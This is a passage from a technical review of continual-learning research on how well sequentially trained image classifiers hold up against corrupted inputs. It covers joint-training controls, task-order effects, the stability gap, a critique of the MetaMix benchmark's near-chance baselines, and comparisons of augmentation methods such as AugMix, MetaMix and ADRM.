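The robot experiment also has a floor effect. Ruiz and colleagues' LIBERO-10 suite had the smallest loss on altered tasks, at 16 points, because the model had little success on them to begin with. It lost nearly all of that success after later training, when most of the suite's success rates were zero.

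In class-incremental learning, chance accuracy falls as classes are added. On Split-CIFAR10-C, which has five tasks of two classes each, a learner that guesses at random among the classes seen so far scores 50% after the first task, 25% after the second and 10% after the fifth. Its backward transfer is −16 points, even though it has learned nothing that it could forget. Studies should therefore report chance accuracy alongside measured accuracy at each stage.

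### Joint training as a control

To find out whether sequential training caused a robustness gap, a researcher needs a joint-training control that uses the same network, training images and image alterations, but mixes all the tasks together. Without this control, a large gap at the end of a sequence doesn't prove that sequential training caused it, because the same network might handle fog just as badly if it had trained on every task at once.

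Chaudhry and colleagues built this comparison into a score called intransigence, which measures a learner's inability to learn something new. After each stage, they compare the learner's accuracy on the newest task with that of a reference model trained on all the data so far. For robustness, a tester can run the comparison on clean and corrupted images and, as before, split the difference in corrupted accuracy into the part due to clean accuracy and the part due to the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. In the example, the sequential learner ended at 80% clean and 50% corrupted accuracy on task 1. Suppose joint training gives 88% and 60%. Training in sequence then lowers corrupted accuracy by 10 points, 8 from lower clean accuracy and 2 from a wider gap. The other 28 points of the gap also occur with joint training.

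The control must also match the amount of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained one network on 20 tasks of rotated handwritten digits, first with the examples shuffled together and then task by task.

| Passes through the data | Shuffled | Task by task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 53% | 30 points |
| 2 | 87% | 49% | 38 points |
| 5 | 89% | 43% | 46 points |

More training helped the shuffled network and hurt the sequential one, so comparing them after unequal training would give a wrong estimate of the effect of learning in sequence. For Pi0, a comparison with a copy fine-tuned equally long on all the tasks at once would help show whether the lost robustness came from the order of the tasks or from fine-tuning in general.

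Training a separate model for each task can give better results than joint training, so joint training isn't necessarily the upper limit. In *Towards a robust experimental framework and benchmark for lifelong language learning*, Hussain, Holla and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on five different tasks. Plain sequential training averaged 68.3%, replay 76.2%, joint training 77.7% and separate models 80.6%. The replay result varied by about five points between runs, so its 1.5-point gap with joint training could be due to chance.

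Joint training can also be the wrong target. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that using it means assuming future tasks will resemble past ones. When the world changes irreversibly, old data can slow a learner down, and a model that trains only on the current task can make fewer errors over its lifetime. They accept joint training as the standard when remembering is itself the goal. Joint training is still a useful control because comparing against it measures what training in sequence changed, whether or not the change was bad.

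"Joint training" can mean different things in different papers, so readers may need to check how each paper uses it. In the *MetaMix* supplement, the results with this label come from a variant of the paper's image-altering method, and the tasks still arrive in sequence.

### Stages, tasks and orders

Testing after every stage shows when a loss happened, unlike comparing only the first and last tests. In Ruiz and colleagues' experiment, success on altered tasks often fell to about zero after the model learned only one or two more tasks. Testing each stage also matters if a company releases an update after each one, because customers use every version, not only the last.

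Per-task results matter for a similar reason. Forgetting on the original Spatial tasks averaged only 2.6 points, but it came from a single task, so the average understates the loss for anyone who relies on that task.

Results also depend on the order of the tasks. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split six classes into three tasks of two and tested all 90 possible sequences. For one method, accuracy differed by as much as 20 points between the easiest and hardest sequences. Most studies test only three to five random sequences. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) also reports a "striking dependency" of final performance on order, based on 50 random sequences in each of several domains.

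The number of orders to test depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate mean accuracy to within ten points at 95% confidence, about 185 random orders are enough, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. This holds however many orders are possible, and fewer are needed if the results span a narrow range. Lai and colleagues calculate that a study with 100 classes would need about 20,000 orders for the same precision and confidence, which is far more than necessary.

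Three random orders have only a 14% chance of including one from the worst 5%. Lai and colleagues therefore propose testing one easy, one hard and one random order. They find the easy and hard orders by measuring how similar the classes are, using a language model's representations of the class names. Putting similar classes such as apples and pears in the same task tends to make the sequence hard, because successive tasks then have less in common. This method takes little compute, but the similarity of class names doesn't measure the effect of fog or blur, so the order that is hardest on clean images may not be the hardest on corrupted ones.

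Hussain and colleagues searched for a hard order by running all 120 orders of their five language tasks, and chose the one with the lowest final accuracy, 62.9%. In their later comparison of methods, the same order averaged 68.3% over five runs. The first score was probably low partly by chance, because picking the lowest of 120 noisy results favors unlucky runs as well as hard orders. Anyone who selects an extreme order should run it again before reporting the score.

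### Drops between the tests

Even a test after every stage can miss a serious failure. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every single training update. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began and then partly or fully recovered before the task ended. They called this the stability gap. (It is a drop over time, unlike the robustness gap.)

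One way to measure robustness across a sequence of tasks is to record the lowest accuracy that each earlier task reaches at any point after the network has learned it, then average these minimums over the earlier tasks. On a sequence of 20 image-classification tasks, a network trained with replay had a final average accuracy of 32.9%, but its average minimum was 0.5%. Accuracy on each earlier task had therefore fallen almost to zero at some point.

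The result depends on how often the tester looks. These are the average minimums for handwritten digits in five tasks, where each task took roughly 500 updates:

| Test after every | Average minimum accuracy |
|---|---|
| Update | 73.0% |
| 10 updates | 77.4% |
| 100 updates | 91.3% |
| 1,000 updates | 91.3% |

The drop also grows as tasks become less alike, and final average accuracy understates this growth. De Lange and colleagues trained networks on three tasks of rotated digits. When they raised the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

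They explain the drop by looking at the gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter. When a new task starts, the network already fits the stored examples well, so their gradient is close to zero. The new task's gradient is large and controls the first updates, which reduce performance on old tasks. As errors on the stored examples rise, their gradient grows and the network relearns what it lost. On this account, replay works partly by restoring performance after it has dropped. The researchers also found the drop in methods without replay that penalise changes to the network's parameters or outputs.

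A bigger buffer of data from earlier tasks doesn't prevent accuracy on them from dropping when a new task begins. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) gave a network all the data from every earlier task, and its accuracy on the first task still dropped severely each time. According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), other researchers have seen the same drop in language models during continued pre-training, and even when successive tasks come from a single distribution.

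The stability gap also occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) tested four algorithms on simple balancing problems, with 50 runs each and frequent tests on earlier tasks. All four showed a sharp drop in performance after at least one change of task, even though they could keep training on every earlier task.

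Attempts to remove the drop have had mixed results. Hess and colleagues tried restricting updates that conflict with old tasks and found no clear, consistent benefit. The method in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) made the drops smaller but didn't improve final performance, so final accuracy alone would not have shown its benefit. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimiser that pulls parameters back more strongly after a task change, and reports substantially better retention than Adam, a standard optimiser.

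A temporary drop in performance during training matters for safety only if people are using the model at the time. If a company trains a car's vision system offline and releases only the finished version, no car drives with the network in its worst state. A system that learns while in use is exposed to the drop unless it keeps running an older copy until the new one has recovered.

De Lange and colleagues measured the drop on clean images. Testing corrupted images too after every update could add 75 times as much computation, but sampling makes this manageable. They found that 1,000 test images per task gave nearly the same results as the full test sets. With only 100, the average minimum accuracy on digits was 69.4% instead of 72.3%, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low. A tester could give each of the 1,000 images a random corruption type and severity, which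 would estimate the average over all 75 combinations with only one test per image. Testing clean versions of the same images would then show how much of each drop is forgetting and how much is lost robustness.

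## Do sequential learners hold up when test inputs are corrupted?

Researchers who have tested sequential learners on corrupted images agree that accuracy falls, but the drops they report vary widely. The worst results come from a 2023 benchmark that Wang and colleagues built for *MetaMix* and believed to be the first of its kind. They split three image datasets into tasks and applied the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions to the test images at all five severities.

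The baseline was a ResNet-18 trained with Dark Experience Replay++ (DER++). DER++ keeps a replay buffer, here of 500 images, with the outputs the network earlier gave for them, and trains the network to keep reproducing those outputs. The results below are for the task-incremental setting.

| Dataset | Tasks | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10-C | 5 tasks of 2 classes | 93.9% | 50.5% | 50% |
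| Split-CIFAR100-C | 10 tasks of 10 classes | 75.6% | 10.6% | 10% |
| Split-miniImageNet-C | 10 tasks of 10 classes | 61.3% | 9.8% | 10% |

All three corrupted scores are at chance level. Wang and colleagues call the baseline's performance "close to random guessing" and conclude that existing methods are highly unreliable for safety-critical use. Taken at face value, the scores mean that a network that classifies clean photographs well does no better than chance on the same photographs with a little fog or extra brightness.

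### A much smaller fall

*PASS++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result for Dynamically Expandable Representation, which is also usually abbreviated DER but has little in common with Dark Experience Replay. The method adds a new feature extractor to the network for each task, then retrains the final classifier on the data still available.

The network learned 50 of CIFAR-100's classes at once and the other 50 in ten groups of five, and it received no task labels at test time. Averaged over all stages, its accuracy was 66.73% on clean images and 47.79% on images with the mildest Gaussian noise, a drop of 19 points that left it with 72% of its clean accuracy. Guessing would have averaged about 1.4%. Brightness, snow and fog reduced accuracy less than Gaussian noise did.

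Most of the differences between the two studies can't explain their conflicting results. For example, Zhu and colleagues used only the mildest severity, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over all five. But the DER++ baseline averaged only 10.79% on Split-CIFAR100-C under brightness changes. If it scored 10% at each of the four higher severities, it scored only about 14% at the mildest, compared with 75.6% on clean images.

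Buffer size doesn't explain it either. Zhu and colleagues let the replay methods keep 20 images per class, or 2,000 in all. When Wang and colleagues raised their buffer from 500 images to 3,000, the baseline's accuracy on corrupted inputs rose from 10.60% to 10.65%. The difference in setting should have favoured DER++, since it had the task label and Dynamically Expandable Representation didn't.

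That leaves the methods themselves. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2023), in *Dual Cognitive Architecture*, used DER++ to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, with a buffer of 200 images. They applied 15 corruptions at five severities and found that accuracy declined quickly as severity rose, so the network must still have been above chance under mild corruption. The experiment nearly replicates the *MetaMix* baseline, although the buffer was smaller and the results appear in a graph instead of as exact values.

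Two more papers report similar results. In *Learn, Unlearn and Relearn* (2023), where training data arrived in successive large batches, an ordinary baseline averaged 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, where guessing would score 10%. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale, 2026) reports that the accuracy of iCaRL, a replay method, also fell on CIFAR-100-C as the corruption became more severe.

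### Signs of a fault in the test

The *MetaMix* tables themselves contain several oddities. Corruptions normally differ in how much harm they do, and they did so for two methods in the same table. AugMix trains on blends of randomly altered images, and MetaMix is a version that learns how to do the blending. These are accuracies on Split-CIFAR100-C:

| Method | Gaussian noise | Fog | Brightness |
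|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ alone | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| DER++ with AugMix | 59.6% | 63.2% | 68.6% |
| DER++ with MetaMix | 61.5% | 66.1% | 71.5% |

Both augmented versions scored about ten points better with brightness corruption than with Gaussian noise. The type of corruption made almost no difference to DER++ on its own.

The pattern is starker in the class-incremental setting. The *MetaMix* supplement reports that, with a 3,000-image buffer, the baseline's accuracy on Split-CIFAR100-C is 0.99% for all 15 corruptions. On Split-miniImageNet-C, with a 500-image buffer, it is 1.01% for all of them. Random guessing among 100 classes would average 1%, but it would be very unlikely to produce 15 identical values, because with 10,000 test images, five severities and five runs, chance alone would move each figure by about 0.02 points.

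A network that predicted the same class for every image would produce a uniform row. It would score 1.00% on a test with equal numbers of each class, or perhaps 0.99% or 1.01% if a few images were missing, for example because the final batch was incomplete.

The failure also seems to have been there from the start of training. On Split-CIFAR10-C with task labels, the baseline's final accuracy and backward transfer imply that it averaged only 51.7% on corrupted images of each task right after learning it. During the first task, the network is an ordinary two-class classifier that has not yet learned anything in sequence. If sequential learning had caused the collapse, the network should have done well on corrupted images of a new task and lost that ability later.

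The class-incremental results on the same dataset also fit this, although the baseline's backward transfer of −46.4 points looks like severe forgetting. A network that always names one of the two newest classes would score 50% on each pair just after training on it and 0% once the next pair arrives, finishing with an average accuracy of 10% and a backward transfer of −50 points. The baseline's final average was similar, at 12.9%.

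Other rows also have problems. MetaMix scored 89.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, but 91.0% on corrupted ones and 94.4% on those with altered brightness. AugMix also did slightly better on corrupted images than on clean ones. It's hard to see why corruption at all severities would improve accuracy, unless the clean and corrupted images were preprocessed differently.

The DeepAugment row also looks wrong. Its average accuracy on corrupted inputs from newly learned tasks works out to 31.6% on Split-CIFAR100-C with the task label and 66.8% without it. A task label only rules out wrong answers, so it can't lower a given network's accuracy. Separate training runs could differ somewhat, but a gap this large suggests an error in at least one of the numbers.

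### A possible cause, and how to check it

A mismatch in input scaling could produce much of this pattern. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Before training, a program typically divides these values by 255, subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a white pixel becomes 2. If the program that loads the corrupted images skips the division by 255, the same pixel becomes 1,018. Inputs this far outside the training range could easily push the network towards the same answer for every image.

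This is an inference from the published numbers, which Wang and colleagues don't discuss. It holds only if AugMix and MetaMix escaped the problem, perhaps because they prepare their images differently. One result hints at this. Both methods include a consistency term, which penalises the network for giving different outputs to an image and its altered copies. When Wang and colleagues removed that term from MetaMix, its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images dropped from 91.01% to 50.45%, exactly the baseline's score, even though it still trained on the altered images. Perhaps the term accounts for all of MetaMix's improvement over the baseline, or perhaps it changes how the program handles images. The researchers may also have reused the baseline's number.

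Mismatched labels are a less likely cause. AugMix could not have scored 89.8% on the corrupted images if their labels were wrong, unless each method used its own copy of the labels.

*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), which introduced DER++, reports 93.88% on the clean CIFAR-10 tasks. This rounds to the 93.9% that Wang and colleagues quote, but their supplement gives 93.56%. If the 93.9% came from the older paper, the headline comparison combines clean and corrupted scores from different networks and possibly different programs. The 0.3-point difference is trivial, but a clean score from another program can't confirm that Wang and colleagues' program was loading images properly.

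Running the undamaged test images through the program that loads the corrupted ones would settle most of this. If DER++ scores about 10% on Split-CIFAR100 instead of 75.6%, the loading program is at fault. If it scores about 75%, the network really is that fragile. Counting how often the network predicts each class would show whether it assigns every image to the same class, and printing the range of pixel values would reveal a scaling error.

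The *MetaMix* paper doesn't link to any code, so an outsider would probably have to retrain the network. That shouldn't take much compute. The supplement lists 91 seconds per training pass for AugMix on Split-CIFAR100-C, so ten tasks of 50 passes each would take under 13 hours. DER++ alone should be faster because it doesn't process the extra altered images. Kundargi and colleagues ran it from Mammoth, an existing library of continual-learning methods.

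Until someone does this, the three baseline scores are poor evidence that sequential learners collapse under corruption. The smaller losses in *PASS++* are more believable because they vary with the type of corruption roughly as ordinary classifiers' losses do.

### Larger images and more methods

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so results on them may not carry over to images from a real camera. In *Semi-parametric Memory Consolidation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on full-sized photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, in ten successive tasks of ten classes each. They then tested it on the same classes with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Their method, BrainCL, stores a heavily compressed version of each image and a small network for each task that reconstructs the images for replay.

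These are the final accuracies on clean images, without task labels:

| Method | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Joint training | 82.9% |
| BrainCL | 74.2% |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 63.5% |
| iCaRL | 48.2% |
| Plain replay | 39.6% |
| EWC, which protects important parameters | 10.9% |

Every method did worse under corruption, and BrainCL did best. Liu and colleagues describe it as significantly more robust than the others, based on graphs of accuracy for each type of corruption at two severities. But BrainCL was almost 11 points ahead of Dynamically Expandable Representation on clean images, so its lead on corrupted images doesn't show that it loses less accuracy under corruption.

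BrainCL may also benefit from training on degraded images. Its network trains only on reconstructed images, which have lost some detail through compression. This could make the network less sensitive to pixelation or JPEG compression, which also remove detail. Liu and colleagues don't separate this effect from the benefit of remembering more images, but they could by training a joint model on reconstructed images too.

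Clean accuracy doesn't always predict which method does best under corruption. Khan, Rasool and Bouaynaya (2024), in *Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)*, compared eleven methods on CIFAR-10-C, with 19 types of corruption. MEMO, which shares the network's general layers between tasks and adds specialised layers for new ones, had the best clean accuracy after nine tasks, at 80.6% compared with 74.8% for ADRM. But MEMO did poorly on corrupted images, while ADRM had the highest accuracy on 15 of the 19 types.

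ADRM trains on altered copies of the stored images, so its lead partly reflects its training method. MEMO's fall is more relevant to testing, because a developer who chose among these methods by clean accuracy alone would have picked MEMO, which does relatively badly on noisy inputs.

Khan and colleagues attribute the drops in performance on corrupted inputs partly to catastrophic forgetting. But their graphs cover only the end of training, so they can't show whether MEMO lost an earlier ability to handle noisy images well or never had it.

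### Does learning in sequence cause the loss?

None of these studies isolates the effect of learning in sequence. Three report a jointly trained network's accuracy on clean images: 94.8% for CIFAR-10 (Khan and colleagues), 92.2% (Gowda and colleagues), and the 82.9% in the table above (Liu and colleagues). None of the three reports that network's accuracy on corrupted images.

In Gowda and colleagues' comparison, DER++ with 200 stored images reached 64.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images without task labels, 27 points below joint training. Its accuracy on corrupted images would therefore be low even if corruption harmed it no more than the jointly trained network. Wang and colleagues state that continual-learning models are "even more vulnerable" to corruption than ordinary ones, but they compare their results with older findings on other networks and datasets, not with a matched joint-training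 control.

*Learn, Unlearn and Relearn* contains one weak hint about the size of the effect. Its baseline scored 68% under corruption, and a version labelled "random initialization" scored 69.3%. If that version started afresh with each new batch of data, as the name suggests, then carrying the old parameters forward lowered the score by only 1.3 points. But large batches of data are less challenging than a series of new classes, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

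To test robustness to adversarial attacks, *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) took four replay methods, including DER++, and added adversarial training, in which a network practises on images altered to fool it. The study compared each sequential learner's gain in robustness with the gain under joint training. Adversarial training made the sequential learners more robust, but it lowered their accuracy on clean images and made them forget clean images faster. They also forgot some of their robustness. These results show that the comparison with joint training is practical, but they concern worst-case perturbations, so they don't measure how much robustness to fog or blur a model would lose by learning tasks in sequence.

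Guo, Chen and Yu's experiment with faint squares also had a joint-training control, and the order of training clearly mattered. But the damage was in the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learner trained on clean data becomes more sensitive to damaged test images.

*PASS++* includes a learner that could serve as a baseline for such comparisons. Zhu and colleagues froze a network's feature extractor after the first 50 classes, represented each class by the average of its features, and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. New classes can't change the old averages, so the result is the same as if the learner had stored all the data. Any remaining robustness gap therefore can't come from the order in which the later classes arrived. A tester could compare this frozen learner with one that keeps updating its features, although the two would also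 differ in how well they had learned the later classes. In their test, the frozen learner was accurate on the classes it already knew but poor on new ones.

### Pretrained models under repeated fine-tuning

The networks in most of these tests began with random parameters. A company today is more likely to start with a large pretrained model and fine-tune it each time new data arrive. Such a model may begin with a small robustness gap, such as DINOv3's gap of about four points on ImageNet-C. Each round of fine-tuning could reduce the model's robustness while its accuracy on clean test images stays high.

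The most direct evidence comes from Ruiz and colleagues' experiment with the robot-control model Pi0, in which success fell far more on altered tasks than on the original ones. But its averages combine results under sensor noise with results under other changes, such as reworded instructions, so they don't show how much the model lost under corruption alone. The experiment also covered only one model and one robot benchmark, and it can't separate the effect of repeated fine-tuning from that of fine-tuning in general.

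A tester needs to compare three versions of the same pretrained model to separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of training in sequence. One stays frozen and gets only a new classifier, another is fine-tuned on all the tasks together, and the last is fine-tuned on them one at a time. Suppose their robustness gaps on the same test images are 5, 12 and 20 points. Fine-tuning itself then widened the gap by 7 points, and doing so in sequence added another 8.

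Testing after every round of fine-tuning would show whether robustness declines steadily or mostly disappears in the first round. If most of it is lost in the first round, a company that fine-tunes once has nearly the same problem as one that fine-tunes every month.

*PASS++* tests a pretrained model only on clean images. Zhu and colleagues froze the model and trained small added modules on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, reaching a final accuracy of 72.1% against an upper bound of 82.8%. Their corruption test used networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't show whether the added modules preserved the pretrained model's robustness. Even with the original parameters frozen, the modules change the features that reach the classifier, and those changes could make the model more sensitive to noise.

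That experiment also excluded 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from pretraining because they overlapped with classes in the later tests. Otherwise the model would already have learned some of the classes it was supposed to learn in sequence. Corruption tests could take a similar precaution, since web images used for pretraining may already include fog and blur.

Fine-tuning on clear images might then make the model worse at recognising streets in fog but not clear ones, so clean tests would miss the forgetting. This would fit the pattern that Ruiz and colleagues found, but it remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning the model in sequence on clear images, then comparing how much accuracy it loses on corruptions that are common in web data and on those that are rare. If the model is forgetting what it learned from corrupted web images, accuracy should fall more on the common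 corruptions.

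## Which training methods raise robustness scores, and do the gains carry over?

Data augmentation trains a classifier on altered copies of its images while keeping the labels the same. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), it remains a dominant approach and consistently improves robustness. But researchers measure the improvement on a fixed set of corruptions, and images from a car's camera will have others. A developer needs to know how much of the gain would remain under corruptions absent from both the training and the benchmark.

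### AugMix

Training on one kind of distortion often teaches a network to handle only that kind. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, instead combine simple operations at random, so the network rarely sees the same alteration twice. Five of the nine operations are geometric: rotating the image, and shearing or shifting it horizontally or vertically. The other four change its colours, for example by solarising it, which inverts the bright pixels. The researchers left out noise, blur, and direct changes to brightness or contrast, because the benchmark tests those. (Two of the colour operations do still adjust contrast automatically.)

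For each training image x, AugMix:

1. builds three chains of one to three random operations and applies each chain to its own copy of x
2. averages the three results, using random weights that sum to 1, to get x_aug
3. blends the average with the original, giving m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug, where m is a random number between 0 and 1

The blending keeps the picture recognisable, which a long chain of operations on its own might not. AugMix makes two such blends of each image and trains the network to minimise:

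- classification loss on x + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the network's class probabilities for the original image and the two blends, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average. It is zero when they agree and at most ln 3, or about 1.1, so a badly garbled blend can add only a limited amount to the loss. The classification loss uses only the original image, so the blends affect training only through the penalty.

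In non-sequential training, the augmentation method AugMix cut the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. Other augmentation methods helped much less. Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, and CutMix, which replaces part of it with a piece of another image, slightly raised the error on CIFAR-10-C.

### Learning how to mix

AugMix draws its mixing weights from the same distributions throughout training. Wang and colleagues argue that this suits a sequential learner poorly, because the best alterations may change from task to task and a network that keeps replaying a few stored images may memorise how they were altered. MetaMix instead chooses the weights with a second network, an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM has about 20,000 parameters, compared with the classifier's 11 million. Its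 inputs include the classifier's loss on stored images and a measure of whether the new and stored data push the classifier's parameters in the same direction.

Each training step divides the nine operations at random into five to seven "pseudo-seen" operations and two to four "pseudo-unseen" ones. The classifier trains on images altered with the pseudo-seen operations. The LSTM then adjusts its weights so that the updated classifier does better on images altered with the pseudo-unseen operations. This imitates the real test, where the corruptions are new to the classifier.

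These are the average accuracies on corrupted images when Wang and colleagues added each method to DER++, with 500 stored images:

| Benchmark | Task label at test time | AugMix | MetaMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR100-C | Yes | 64.02% | 66.43% | 2.4 points |
| Split-CIFAR100-C | No | 22.98% | 26.05% | 3.1 points |
| Split-miniImageNet-C | Yes | 52.74% | 55.32% | 2.6 points |
| Split-miniImageNet-C | No | 16.86% | 19.02% | 2.2 points |

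MetaMix's gains over AugMix are more believable than its huge lead over plain DER++, whose near-chance scores may come from a fault in the test. On Split-CIFAR100-C, the averages had a standard deviation of less than one point across five runs, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gains. But on Split-miniImageNet-C with task labels, MetaMix did worse than AugMix on contrast (41.7% against 43.5%) and pixelation (49.8% against 51.3%).

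In its published loss, MetaMix, like AugMix, uses altered images only in the consistency penalty. Removing the penalty would therefore turn it back into plain DER++, which would explain why the two scored exactly the same in that experiment, so the match isn't evidence of a fault in the test.

There is little sign that MetaMix's gain comes from adapting to a sequence of tasks. On Split-CIFAR100-C with task labels, backward transfer on corrupted images was −19.70 points for AugMix and −19.67 for MetaMix, so the two forgot almost equally. Average accuracy when each task was first learned, calculated from the final scores, was 81.8% for AugMix and 84.1% for MetaMix, so MetaMix already had its whole advantage at that point. Without task labels, it had about two-thirds of its advantage at that point, and the rest came from forgetting less.

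Other experiments in the *MetaMix* supplement fit this. Replacing the LSTM with a network that keeps no information about earlier tasks lowered accuracy from 66.43% to 66.27%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Using all nine operations at once, without the pseudo-seen and pseudo-unseen split, gave 65.49%. Storing 3,000 images instead of 500 helped far more than either feature. AugMix then reached 74.11%, and MetaMix's lead over it shrank to about 1.5 points.

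Adding MetaMix to DER++ lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with task labels from 93.56% to 89.51%, a 63% increase in errors. AugMix scored 89.39%, so the drop seems to come from augmentation in general and not from learning the weights. The true drop may be smaller, because MetaMix oddly scored lower on clean images than on corrupted ones.

Learning the weights roughly doubles the training time, from 91 to 179 seconds per pass through the data. Wang and colleagues don't report how AugMix performs when trained for twice as long, so longer training might achieve some of MetaMix's gain without the LSTM.

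MetaMix's loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile only if inputs are corrupted often enough. If DER++ really scores 50.45% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MetaMix has the higher overall accuracy once more than 9% of inputs are corrupted. If a corrected test gave DER++ 75%, the threshold would be 20%. An error in the DER++ score could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong method for a car that rarely drives in bad weather.

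### Altering the replay buffer

Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM) alters only stored images. Khan and colleagues designed it because a network that keeps replaying the same small buffer, here 1,024 images, can fit those images too closely. They alter each one with the fast gradient sign method:

- x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's loss. The method moves every value in that direction by ε, chosen at random between 1/255 and 16/255 of the full range. The network misclassifies some of the altered copies but not others, and ADRM replays both kinds alongside the originals.

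ADRM's clean accuracy depends on how much of the buffer it alters. These are the final accuracies after nine tasks on CIFAR-10:

| Altered share of the buffer | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain replay) | 67.62% |
| 10% | 74.76% |
| 25% | 72.39% |
| 50% | 69.20% |
| 75% | 68.59% |
| 100% | 65.39% |

Altering 10% of the buffer improved clean accuracy by seven points over plain replay, while altering all of it slightly lowered accuracy. The pattern was less regular with only two tasks, where altering 25% worked best and altering 100% worked better than altering 50%.

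Khan and colleagues say that altering more of the buffer makes the network more robust but less accurate on new data. They also report that the version with 10% of the buffer altered did best of those compared under adversarial attack, which is hard to reconcile with that trade-off. A table of accuracy on corrupted inputs for each altered share would help settle this, but they show the corruption results only as graphs.

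ADRM ranked first on 15 of the 19 corruption types, but that count doesn't show how far ahead it was. Moving every colour value up or down by a small amount produces something like faint noise, so ADRM's training may partly prepare models for the noise corruptions in the test. Khan and colleagues mention Gaussian and impulse noise among the types on which it led. They also used brightness and contrast adjustments, both of which are test corruptions, as standard augmentation. If every method received the same adjustments, this didn't favour ADRM, but two of the 19 scores measure performance on types of corruption the models were trained on.

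### Methods that don't alter images

Local Classifier Alignment (LCA) works on the last stage of a network. Tran and colleagues start with a pretrained vision transformer, fine-tune small added modules on each task, and merge the modules. Each task also has its own classifier, which stays fixed after that task is learned. Later merges change the network's features, so the old classifiers no longer fit them well.

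LCA corrects this by retraining all the classifiers together. For each class, it stores the mean and covariance of the features, then draws 512 artificial feature vectors from a normal distribution with those values. The classifiers train on these vectors with a loss that has two parts for each class:

- average of ℓ(z) + λ · average of |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)|

Here ℓ is the loss on one vector, and z and z′ are two vectors from the same class. The second part penalises a classifier that does well on some examples of a class and badly on others.

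Tran and colleagues tested LCA on 19 corruption types at all five severities. LCA raised average accuracy by slightly more than 2 points on CIFAR-100-C and by 2.5 points on the small perturbations of CIFAR-100-P. They mainly compared it with the same merging method without LCA. LCA also helped when they added it to two other methods, MOS and SLCA.

However, LCA also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 92.8% to 94.8%, so the robustness gap probably changed very little. This comparison is rough, because the clean figures are averages over all stages of training and the corrupted ones may not be. LCA seems to have made the model better at classification in general rather than less sensitive to fog.

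It is also unclear whether the penalty or the retraining improved the scores on corrupted images. The researchers separated their effects on some uncorrupted datasets. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, accuracy was 66.5% without retraining, 71.3% with ordinary retraining and 75.0% with retraining and the penalty. They don't report the same comparison for CIFAR-100-C.

SACK (Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge) changes how often a learner trains on each new class. It can work alongside replay but doesn't choose what to replay. A language model lists visual features of each new class, such as round ears for a bear. An interpretability tool then matches the network's neurons to the concepts they respond to. Classes that resemble what the network already knows appear more often early in a task, and by the end all classes are equally likely.

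Kundargi and colleagues tested SACK under corruption only with iCaRL, using three corruptions (contrast, frost and JPEG compression) at severities 1, 3 and 5. SACK often kept accuracy 3–5% higher at the two lower severities but made almost no difference at severity 5. On clean images, it raised iCaRL's final accuracy by only 1.15 points, from 49.35% to 50.50%. The larger benefit under mild corruption may therefore be a real gain in robustness, but the test included no noise or blur. The researchers also added SACK to four other methods in their clean tests, so they could extend the corruption test to those.

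### When training images resemble the test

Training operations can resemble the test corruptions even when those corruptions are left out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks using AugMix with one operation at a time and tested them on motion blur. None of the operations was a blur, but the geometric ones greatly improved accuracy while the colour ones didn't. The geometric operations helped because AugMix overlays several slightly shifted copies of a picture, which makes it look blurred. Solarising resembles impulse noise, because both put bright pixels where they don't belong.

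To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration by the average change it makes to a trained network's features. They then calculate the distance between a corruption c and the most similar of many sampled training alterations a:

- distance = minimum over a of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖

They use the minimum because a few similar training examples are enough to keep error low. In one experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise and tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

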